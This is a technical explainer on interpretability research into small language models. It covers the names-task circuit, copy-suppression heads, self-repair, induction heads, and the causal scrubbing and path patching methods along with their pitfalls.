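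The object being given can also affect how well the full model does. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 Small 300 prompts with eight objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gives "the keys" (93.3 per cent), and on 7.5 per cent of the rest. With other random selections of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75 to 93.3 per cent. They counted a failure whenever the model's first word was not the recipient's name, so these figures are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent, which is based on only the two names. A feature labelled "cryptographic keys" was strongly active in the failures and seemed to explain them, but removing it did not help. Accuracy on the prompts with "the keys" went from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent.

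### Two word orders, two sets of signals

All the scores so far are based on the assumption that the task has one circuit. But in some prompts the recipient comes first ("Mary and John … John gave", which researchers call ABBA), and in others the giver does ("John and Mary … John gave", BABA). Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and compared the circuits in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*.

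Their method, ACC++, identifies what makes a given head attend to a given word. It splits the incoming vector into what each earlier component wrote, then splits each of those contributions along the directions the head's query and key weights respond to. It removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold (for this task, 2.5 times an equal share of attention). The removed pieces are the signals, and the method repeats the process for the heads that wrote them, back to the start of the model. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompts, so the choice of comparison cannot bias the result. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and the method doesn't trace why an MLP wrote what it did.

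Franco and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, 100 for each of 15 wordings in each name order, ABBA and BABA. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two families, one for each order, regardless of wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped by wording instead. Many heads in GPT-2 Small received the same signals in both families, but the combined signals that determined what Name Mover 9.9 looked for pointed in partly opposite directions in the two orders.

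The researchers had a language model read the 40 passages in which each signal was strongest and write a short label for it. In a BABA prompt about Jack and Kelly, it labeled one signal "second item in a parallel pair". Four heads write this signal at "Kelly", and the S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes it at "to", so head 9.9 matches the two and attends to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the recipient is the first item, and 9.9 relies on vaguer structural cues.

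This fits well with the finding that what matters is whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". It also complicates the label "S-Inhibition". In the BABA case, 8.6 seems to direct 9.9's attention towards the right name rather than away from the wrong one. Because a head's attention always sums to 1, these have nearly the same effect when there are only two names. The original patching experiments could not have distinguished them, but a test using sentences with three names might.

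Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive but not conclusive. A second language model judged whether each label fitted the strongest passages better than random ones, and 63 per cent of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 Small passed a statistical test. The median accuracy of these judgements was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Many of the strongest passages for "second item in a parallel pair" are computer code or formulas, with names such as "ballY", and others are biomedical text about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2, so applying that label to a sentence about Kelly is an extrapolation. The split into two families doesn't depend on the descriptions.

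### What changing one head at a time can miss

Most of the evidence for this circuit comes from changing one head, or one class of heads, and measuring the effect on the answer. Researchers then reuse that measurement when they describe the whole circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine whether this reuse is justified. A head that adds 0.5 to the logit difference may add a different amount after an earlier head has changed.

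The difficulty shows up with just two heads. Let a and b be single numbers that stand for the outputs of an earlier head A and a later head B. Suppose that both are 0 on the clean prompt and that B, left to itself, always produces half of A's value. Now take two hypotheses about the logit difference, leaving out any constant:

- without interaction: a + b
- with interaction: a + b + a × (b − a/2)

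| Intervention | a | b | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 2, let B recompute | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2, hold B at its clean value | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The first two rows show ordinary patching, where the hypotheses agree and would agree for any other values. When only A is patched, B takes the value a/2, so the bracket is 0. When only B is patched, a is 0. The product term is therefore 0 in both cases, and researchers can detect it only by controlling both heads at once. With five heads instead of two, and terms up to the third power, ordinary patching cannot detect 71.4 per cent of the dimensions of the space of possible formulas.

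Real heads don't follow such an exact rule, so the term is hard to detect but not completely hidden. In 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two larger models, Kadu and colleagues worked out which product term the connection between two sites would hide. In 171 of those runs, the term was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. This shows how easily an interaction could be missed, but not whether one exists. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trained models further so that each task depended on very few edges, and found at least one pair of interacting edges in every resulting circuit.

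To look for an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues combine four measurements. Y(u, v) is the logit difference with A set to u and B set to v, and 0 means the clean output:

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect with A clean. If the two effects are equal, T is 0. In the example above, T is (5 − 2) − (3 − 0) = 0 without the interaction and (9 − 0) − (3 − 0) = 6 with it. Ordinary patching generally doesn't provide either measurement in the first bracket.

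They applied the test to GPT-2 Small, with the four S-Inhibition heads as A and the three Name Movers as B. Across three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations of heads and prompt passed a screening for usable signal. In the median combination, the root mean square of T over 256 pairs of replacement values was 0.00709 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's typical effect. Single pairs could deviate more, and the largest deviation in each combination had a median of 17.4 per cent. A Name Mover's output therefore has mostly the same effect on the answer whether or not an S-Inhibition head has changed.

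The S-Inhibition label is a claim that these heads change where the Name Mover attends and therefore what it writes. The experiment sets the Name Mover's output directly, so it doesn't test that mechanism, and its result neither supports nor weakens the label.

Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates. They required T to be below 0.10 logits and below 1 per cent of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, and T met both limits in all eight templates. The limits were generous, and the researchers set them after seeing the first results. The 0.10-logit limit is more than ten times what they had already measured. The full range was typically 6.47 times the typical effect, so the 1 per cent limit allows about 6.5 per cent on the earlier scale.

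Kadu and colleagues had also planned to compare the S-Inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task (0.5, 1.2, 2.9 and 3.4). T was more than ten times the computation's numerical noise in all 281 cases for the published pairs, but in only 111 of 268 for the control pairs, too few for a reliable comparison. The controls also sit in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference could have reflected depth rather than role. Because the registered plan required every criterion to pass, they treat the whole result as exploratory.

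## An attention head that lowers the probability of repeated words

In the names task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of the right answer, so Wang and colleagues called it a Negative Name Mover. That label describes the head's effect on one kind of sentence, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a head that makes the model worse at something. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on ordinary text and concluded that its main function isn't specific to names.

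### Copy suppression in one sentence

They call this function copy suppression, and it has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends from the current position to that word's earlier occurrence.
3. The head's output lowers the word's logit.

The phrase "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". By layer 10, earlier components have added so much of the output direction for "love" to the residual stream at "and" that "love" is a leading prediction. The head computes its query from the residual stream at "and", and this query matches the key at the position of "love". The head therefore attends to "love", and the output it computes from that position lowers the logit of "love". This makes "war" more likely without raising its logit, because the probabilities must sum to 1. To use invented numbers,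 if "love" and "war" were the only possible next words and "love" were ahead by 1 logit, "war" would have a probability of 27 per cent. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 would raise the probability of "war" to 73 per cent.

The same steps explain the head's behaviour in the names task. The Name Movers in layer 9 copy "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not enough to change the model's answer. The head seems to oppose correct answers only because the copied word is the correct answer in this task.

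Copy suppression also seems to explain "anti-induction", which researchers had described separately. In a repeated sequence, some heads lower the logit of the word that came next the first time, whereas an induction head raises it. McDougall and colleagues scored heads on anti-induction using random tokens, and on copy suppression using the names task. Across several models, heads with positive scores on one tended to have high scores on the other, and head 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both.

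### Evidence from the weights

McDougall and colleagues first used the weights of head 10.7 to calculate, for every token in the vocabulary, how the head's output would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". An earlier "the" is little help in predicting whether another will follow, so the model presumably does little copying of such words for the head to suppress.

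They then tested where the head attends. They built a query from the output direction of one token, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the same token's key in 95.7 per cent of cases. A head that only matches identical words might also pass this test, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits. The researchers repeated the test with queries built from input tokens instead of predicted ones, and found a much weaker pattern. The head therefore seems to respond to the word the model is about to predict, not the word at the current position.

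Both calculations use artificially pure vectors. On real text, when the researchers kept only the part of the query that lay along the predicted word's output direction, the head's attention to that word often dropped sharply. Something else in the residual stream also helps direct the head's attention, but they could not identify it.

### Keeping only the claimed function

McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They first looked at the 5 per cent of positions where the head helped the model most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80 per cent of a sample of these positions, a word from earlier in the text was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. For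 example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head makes a third "Adobe" less likely, and the actual next word is "passwords".

These are the head's most useful moments, so they don't show what it does the rest of the time. To measure that, the researchers designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. An attention head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

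- It keeps only the vectors from the 5 per cent of words in the text that the model most strongly predicts will come next, and replaces the other vectors with averages.
- From each remaining vector, it keeps only the part that lowers the logit of the word the vector came from.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, it keeps the part of the output that comes from "love" and lowers "love". If the head did nothing but suppress copies in this sense, the ablation would leave the model's predictions unchanged. The researchers scored it as

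share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The comparison case, "head ablated", replaces the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average. Most of the head's effect on the model's loss comes through this direct contribution. For example, if ablating the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and the selective ablation gave 0.023, the share explained would be 0.77. The measured share was 76.9 per cent, and 88.1 per cent for the 1 per cent of positions where the head had the largest effect.

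The 76.9 per cent figure is a share of the head's influence on the model's predictions, not of the times it suppresses copies or of its benefit. Benefit is measured by loss, the penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. The selective ablation preserved 82 per cent of the head's average effect on loss, but only 45 per cent when the researchers counted the size of every change regardless of its direction. The head makes the prediction worse at almost as many positions as it makes it better, so many errors can cancel out in the average. Copy suppression therefore explains the head's overall benefit well, but explains its effect on loss at each position much less well.

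Most of the missing share comes from restricting the head's output. Restricting only the output left 81.1 per cent of the effect, while restricting only which words count left 95.2 per cent. Part of the difference probably arises because the ablation discards variants of the same word. In 42 per cent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a word, that word was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90 per cent of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of the word, such as "prison" when the text had "prisons".

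Two further results make the 76.9 per cent less impressive. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50 per cent on the same kind of test, although none scored as high as head 10.7. The ablation also uses the head's actual attention, so it restricts which words count without having to predict how much attention each one gets. When the researchers recalculated the attention using only the output directions of the words in the text, the share explained fell to 25 per cent. They raised it to 61 per cent by including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

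### Why ordinary text supports a stronger claim

In the names task, the word that head 10.7 suppresses is always a person's name that already appears in the sentence, and it is nearly always both the model's prediction and the right answer. The same measurements therefore fit the descriptions "lowers names", "opposes the right answer" and "suppresses predicted copies". In ordinary text, a suppressed word may lack some of these properties. "Adobe", for example, is not a person's name, and it was the wrong prediction.

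A head could also suppress names here and do something unrelated everywhere else. Because OpenWebText resembles GPT-2's training text, the score weights the head's other activities roughly by how much they affect predictions. A rare but important function could still barely affect the average. The result also concerns only one head in one model, though McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia family of research models.

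McDougall and colleagues did not establish why training produces such a head. Wang and colleagues had guessed that negative heads make the model's predictions less confident. Removing head 10.7's direct effect did turn GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits the guess, but McDougall and colleagues note that the head's effect on confidence could be a side effect of suppressing copies.

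### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

A head that suppresses what earlier heads promote complicates any experiment that ablates those earlier heads. Researchers use two measures of a component's importance. Its direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they ablate the component and let all later components recompute. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

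self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right word's logit. Ablating the head reduces this effect to about 0, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Judging the head only by the fall in the logit would put its contribution at 0.2, less than half its direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this on a large scale in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a particular player plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation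 might also break later components. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

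The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair, though Wang and colleagues had suspected that it produced the backup heads. McGrath and colleagues speculate that components sometimes fail during ordinary training, which would favor models that tolerate such failures, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text and found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was less consistent than in the earlier experiments, and for one head it could range from almost nothing to more than the original effect, depending on the word. Some of it comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes the logits, rather than from other components compensating. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including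 other components' support for the right word. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

Another part comes from neurons that work much like copy suppression. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If researchers ablate the early component, the later one has nothing to respond to and stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, as if the model had repaired 0.7 of the damage. The early component's importance is 1 if measured by what it adds to the logit, or 0.3 if measured by what the model loses without it.

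### How much of the repair is copy suppression?

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in the names task. They ablated the Name Movers, recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed, and divided each change by the total. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair. When they replaced only the input these heads receive from the Name Movers, the heads' bias toward the recipient's name over the giver's disappeared. This is good evidence that the Name Movers' copying triggers the suppression in this task.

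Most of the rest came from backup heads. When the Name Movers promote a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Removing the Name Movers reverses both responses, and both changes raise the right answer's logit. It is unclear what the backup heads respond to. Removing the name's output direction from the signal they receive made little difference to most of them, so they don't seem to rely on the same information as copy suppression.

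Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, confirmed that the backup heads compensate when the Name Movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. To find such heads, they propose ablating each candidate once in the intact model and once with the Name Movers already removed, then looking for the heads whose effect increases most. This ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. To use this method, researchers must already know which heads to remove first.

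Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest an emergency response to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues against this by changing the Name Movers gradually. Its scale, λ, runs from 1 (their normal output) through 0 (no preference between the names) to −1 (their output when the names are exchanged). If a later head switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. For seven of the ten later heads in the circuit, it instead followed a nearly straight line:

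contribution = constant + slope × λ

All seven slopes were negative, so these heads help the right answer less when the Name Movers help it more. The slope for 10.7 was −0.886, seven times the next largest, so removing the Name Movers' preference raises 10.7's contribution to the logit difference by about 0.89. The results for the other negative head, 11.10, did not fit a line until the researchers also controlled 10.7, through which it receives much of its information. The lines predicted the results at intermediate values well, though other smooth curves might too. On this account, the heads already oppose the Name Movers in the undamaged model, and ablating the Name Movers only weakens that opposition. This agrees well with copy suppression, but Rushing and Nanda had judged self-repair unlikely to have a single explanation, and ten heads on one task are not enough to overturn that view.

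Whole layers also often oppose each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern doesn't explain head 10.7.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit discovery. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they will still stand out even if an ablation understates their effects. Researchers are more likely to miss components near the cut-off and those whose loss the model fully compensates for.

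### Suppression forms after copying

One theory from McDougall and colleagues is that models first learn to copy words too readily, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and that suppressing heads then form to correct this. The researchers suggested checking the theory on copies of a model saved during training.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) provide some of this evidence in *Copying Before Suppression*. They tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters on the names task, checking which of the two names had the higher logit. All three models got worse at the task before improving. After 2,000 training steps, the smallest chose the right name on only 31.7 per cent of prompts, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, though its loss on general text was falling steadily.

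To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose replacement improved the answer at this low point, then tested them on new names and sentences. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models, in order of size. This shows that the heads made the answer worse, but not that they copied anything. Dahiya and Blondin then changed only the name information that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name. The heads now supported the substituted name instead, which justifies calling them copying heads.

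They then identified the head whose replacement did the most harm at the end of training and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. In the smallest model it developed as follows:

| Training step | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Direct effect on that name |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

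The head was almost inactive when the model did worst. To test whether the head's later development would have helped, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at that point and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, 35 per cent of the way to its final value. In the same experiment, it rose 68 per cent of the way in the 410-million-parameter model and 41 per cent in the largest.

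The order fits the theory that suppression corrects earlier copying, but Dahiya and Blondin note that they haven't shown that one causes the other. That would require changing how copying develops during training and seeing whether suppression changes too. It's also unclear whether their suppressing heads do what 10.7 does. Their heads attend to an earlier occurrence of a word and lower its logit, but these measurements don't show that they attend to it because the model is predicting that word. They also lower the wrong name's logit, which helps the model, whereas 10.7 lowers the right name's. Like "Negative Name Mover", the label "suppressing head" here describes an effect on one task.

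The copying heads raise a different problem for role labels, because a head's effect can change during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, the heads that were harmful at step 2,000 later became helpful as the rest of the model changed.

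## Induction heads: testing a written explanation

Most of the labels so far depend on separate experiments on where a head attends, what it writes, and which later heads it affects. Researchers can also write down a whole explanation as a set of claims and test them all at once. They have done this most thoroughly for induction heads, which supply part of the position signal in the names circuit.

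### Continuing a repeated pattern

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs". The tokens of the name are "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should predict "ley". In the standard account, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in a two-layer model without MLPs, two heads produce this prediction:

1. At the first "ley", a previous-token head in the first layer attends one position back and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "urs".
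2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token. This query matches the key at the first "ley", which now includes the information about "urs", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies "ley", which raises its logit.

The first step is needed because a head compares only the vectors at two positions, and without that step, the vector at "ley" would contain nothing about the token before it. If the current token hasn't occurred before, the induction head attends to the start of the text and does almost nothing. No step depends on what the tokens mean, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads show the same attention pattern on repeated sequences of random tokens.

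The standard test for identifying induction heads now uses random tokens. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, its attention to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token averages more than 0.3. It counts as a previous-token head if it gives more than 0.5 of its attention to the preceding token. These scores measure only attention, and *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports heads that lost the induction pattern during training but still mattered for induction. They had begun attending to the earlier copy itself instead of the token after it.

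Ablation confirms that both kinds of head matter. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest much worse, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that ablating eight previous-token heads in Pythia 1B reduced its accuracy on an induction test from 4.05 per cent to 0, whereas accuracy was 4.40 per cent after ablating random heads. The starting accuracy is very low, but the account does predict a drop. Neither experiment tests what the heads read from each other.

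### From a label to three claims

"Induction head" is a name for an attention pattern, so a head that shows the pattern can hardly fail to deserve it. The three steps above are more exposed, because they imply where each input to the induction head comes from:

- The query comes only from the current token's own vector.
- The key comes only from the previous-token head, which always reads the token one position back.
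- The value comes only from the vector of the token the head attends to.

If these claims are true, a researcher should be able to replace everything else that reaches the induction head's query, key and value without harming the model's predictions.

### Causal scrubbing, step by step

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, turned this reasoning into a general procedure in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation of a model implies that many changes inside the model should make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes as many of those changes as possible at once and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

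Their illustration is a small model that receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the second, and component D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and component C are irrelevant. The procedure is:

1. Draw the model as a graph of computations and the explanation as a smaller graph, then match each node of the explanation to a node of the model.
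2. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7).
3. Start at the output and work backwards. For each component that matters according to the explanation, pick a random input that gives the same value at the matching node. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
4. For components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, pick any input at random.
5. Do the same for whatever feeds each component, back to the start of the model. A may end up with its first number from one input and its other two from another.
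6. Run the model on this patchwork, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

This is resampling on a large scale, and it preserves only the relationships that the explanation lists.

A more detailed explanation permits more replacements, which makes the test harder. Redwood Research also studied a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. It tested three explanations, all of which identified the same three heads as informing the output. The one that also described how two of the heads work recovered 88 per cent of the model's performance. The one that described only the third head's workings recovered 84 per cent, and the one that described all three recovered 72 per cent. In that last test, a single run could combine pieces of 51 inputs.

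### Six versions of the induction account

A companion post, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), applies the method to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. From the attention patterns, the researchers identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. They tested on web text, at tokens after which induction is often useful, whether or not it helped in each case.

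The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the induction heads received a different text, the loss rose to 0.213. The researchers scored each version of the explanation by how much of this difference it recovered:

share recovered = (0.213 − loss after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The simple account recovered 35 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers revised this account, with separate scores for scrubbing only the query, key or value.

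| Version of the explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what first-layer heads typically pass on from the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as reading only the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
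| Gives the previous-token head two modes | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The query part of the explanation did worst at first, even though it seems almost trivial. This is probably because many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads apparently learned to read these copies as well as the original vector. The simple account correctly described the query as concerning the current token, but it left out the copies as a source of that information.

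The next shortfall suggested that the heads match more than one token. In the Dursley example, "D" and "urs" both match the earlier text, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. Allowing three tokens raised the total from 62 to 76 per cent. Elhage and colleagues had noted that some induction heads might work this way, and separate evidence later came from their own work, which used a different method. After they corrected a software error in one of their diagrams, it showed two induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

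Part of the remaining gap came from the test itself. Head 0.2, for example, attends from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic". Because a first-layer head reads only the tokens' own vectors, attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the current one. But scrubbing took the attention pattern from another text, where the copies were in different places, so the head read unrelated words. Leaving this head and three others untouched raised the score to 91 per cent, but made the explanation less specific about them. The researchers therefore tried a more specific claim, that three of the heads would work just as well if they attended only to the current token, and still recovered 86 per cent.

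The last revision concerned the previous-token head. In "I've", it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I", and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself. The researchers used a few simple rules to sort positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps only within each group. This brought the score to 89 per cent, though they say the rules are clearly incomplete.

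The two kinds of head can together perform induction, but in this trained model the induction heads also used other inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the two kinds of head as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model.

Even the 89 per cent is mainly evidence about where the induction heads get their information. The researchers only removed connections and didn't give most nodes a meaning such as "the previous token was urs", so a head could pass the test whatever it computed from the remaining inputs. The evidence that induction heads match tokens and copy them comes from elsewhere, including the weights. Elhage and colleagues found that all the induction heads in their own two-layer model scored near the maximum on statistics for both matching and copying.

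### Listing the paths that matter

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) made this focus on paths explicit in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to change the signal between chosen heads and measure the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead listed every path from input to output that they believed mattered, then patched all the others with values from a second text. If a head lies on both a listed path and an unlisted one, the procedure makes a separate copy of its computation for each. This is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that needs only two inputs per test and makes no claim about what any component represents.

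They studied a model of the same design, with the same head labels, but changed the scoring. They included every token of the text, not only those where induction tends to help, and took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging:

share explained = 1 − (average change when unlisted paths are patched) / (average change when all paths through the induction heads are patched)

On this stricter measure, the simple account explained 28.2 per cent. Adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6 per cent, and matching up to three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. Both revisions had also helped in the earlier experiments.

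To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual words in an article about the musician Jon Batiste. After "Newport Folk" and a later "Newport", the intact model predicted "Folk", but the next word was "Jazz". With paths through head 1.5 patched, the model was worse at induction and so did better on "Jazz". However, it did worse at predicting "Newport" itself, or the "Bat" in "Batiste", when these had appeared earlier. Induction couldn't explain that, because the words before them were different from the first time.

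Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them, and makes the model more likely to predict them again. They checked this on two subsets of the text. Where induction was likely to help, the explanation missed about 24 per cent of the baseline effect. Where the next word was an uncommon one that had already appeared, it missed about 54 per cent. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the overall score to 73.5 per cent. The label "induction head" therefore describes only part of what head 1.5 does, although it would presumably still qualify as one in a test on repeated random tokens.

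Researchers can make such a claim more specific through their choice of second text. Given the text "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 Small usually continues with another number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help it detect that a number precedes the hyphen. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1 per cent to 82.5 per cent, and doing the same to head 6.1 reduced it to 83.9 per cent. Patching in a different number left it at about 88 per cent. This fits the idea that the heads respond more to the presence of a number than to its size, though the researchers call this speculation.

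### How a wrong explanation can score well

If an explanation is true, the replacements it permits should not reduce performance, so a clear drop refutes at least one of its claims as written. A high score is weaker evidence. The explanation "everything matters" always scores 100 per cent, because it permits no replacements. An incomplete list of paths can also score highly. Suppose five identical components vote on an answer and the majority decides. A list of any three gets a perfect score, because those three determine the result even when the other two are replaced.

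Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) examined such cases in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using small programs whose workings they knew. The method did well in one test, on a program they wrote to add four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 possible orders as explanations. Those equivalent to the true one had essentially no error, and the error grew as more of the steps were wrong.

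However, the method tests a node only by its results. An explanation with a single node labelled "sorts the list" passes whether the program uses quicksort or mergesort. In a discussion of the post, one contributor replied that breaking the node into the steps of quicksort would make the explanation fail if the program used mergesort. Researchers can therefore make the test stricter, but only by making the explanation more specific. More detail doesn't help if two properties always occur together in the data. In the names task, for example, scrubbing could not distinguish whether head 10.7 "lowers names" or "suppresses predicted copies".

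Errors can also cancel. In another program from Scheurer and colleagues, the task is to add a list of numbers whose last entry is either 1 or −1. The program adds them all but always gives an answer that is too high by 2. A false explanation leaves out the last number, so scrubbing may replace it:

| Actual last number | Replacement | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
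| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 in both columns, so the false explanation scores 100 per cent. Changes in error are more likely to cancel out like this when the model is bad at the task, because replacements then have more room to improve its answers. Scheurer and colleagues advise checking individual examples. The absolute measure that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used would have revealed the problem, since the error on each example changes by 1 on average, ignoring direction.

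In an appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, the researchers say they prefer averages to checks of individual examples because a model's outputs contain noise that an explanation shouldn't have to account for. A reader of the *Pitfalls* post objected that something with no net effect on the test data might matter a great deal on other data. The better measure depends on whether the aim is to explain why a model performs well on average or why it gives each answer.

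### What the method's authors concluded

Redwood Research described several of these weaknesses from the start. In one of its examples, an explanation of the names task omits the Negative Name Movers. Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can hide the absence of heads that support it, as it can with faithfulness scores.

The appendix has a more extreme case, in which a model is asked for an unpredictable bit, 0 or 1, and can answer "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy mode, a right answer gains 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right answer gains 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy mode and declines in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points. One false explanation is that the model has access to the right answers in hard mode. To test it, scrubbing replaces about half of the hard questions with easy ones on which the model happens to guess the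 bit that the hard question required. The average rises to about 2.6 points because the choice of replacements supplies information that the model lacks.

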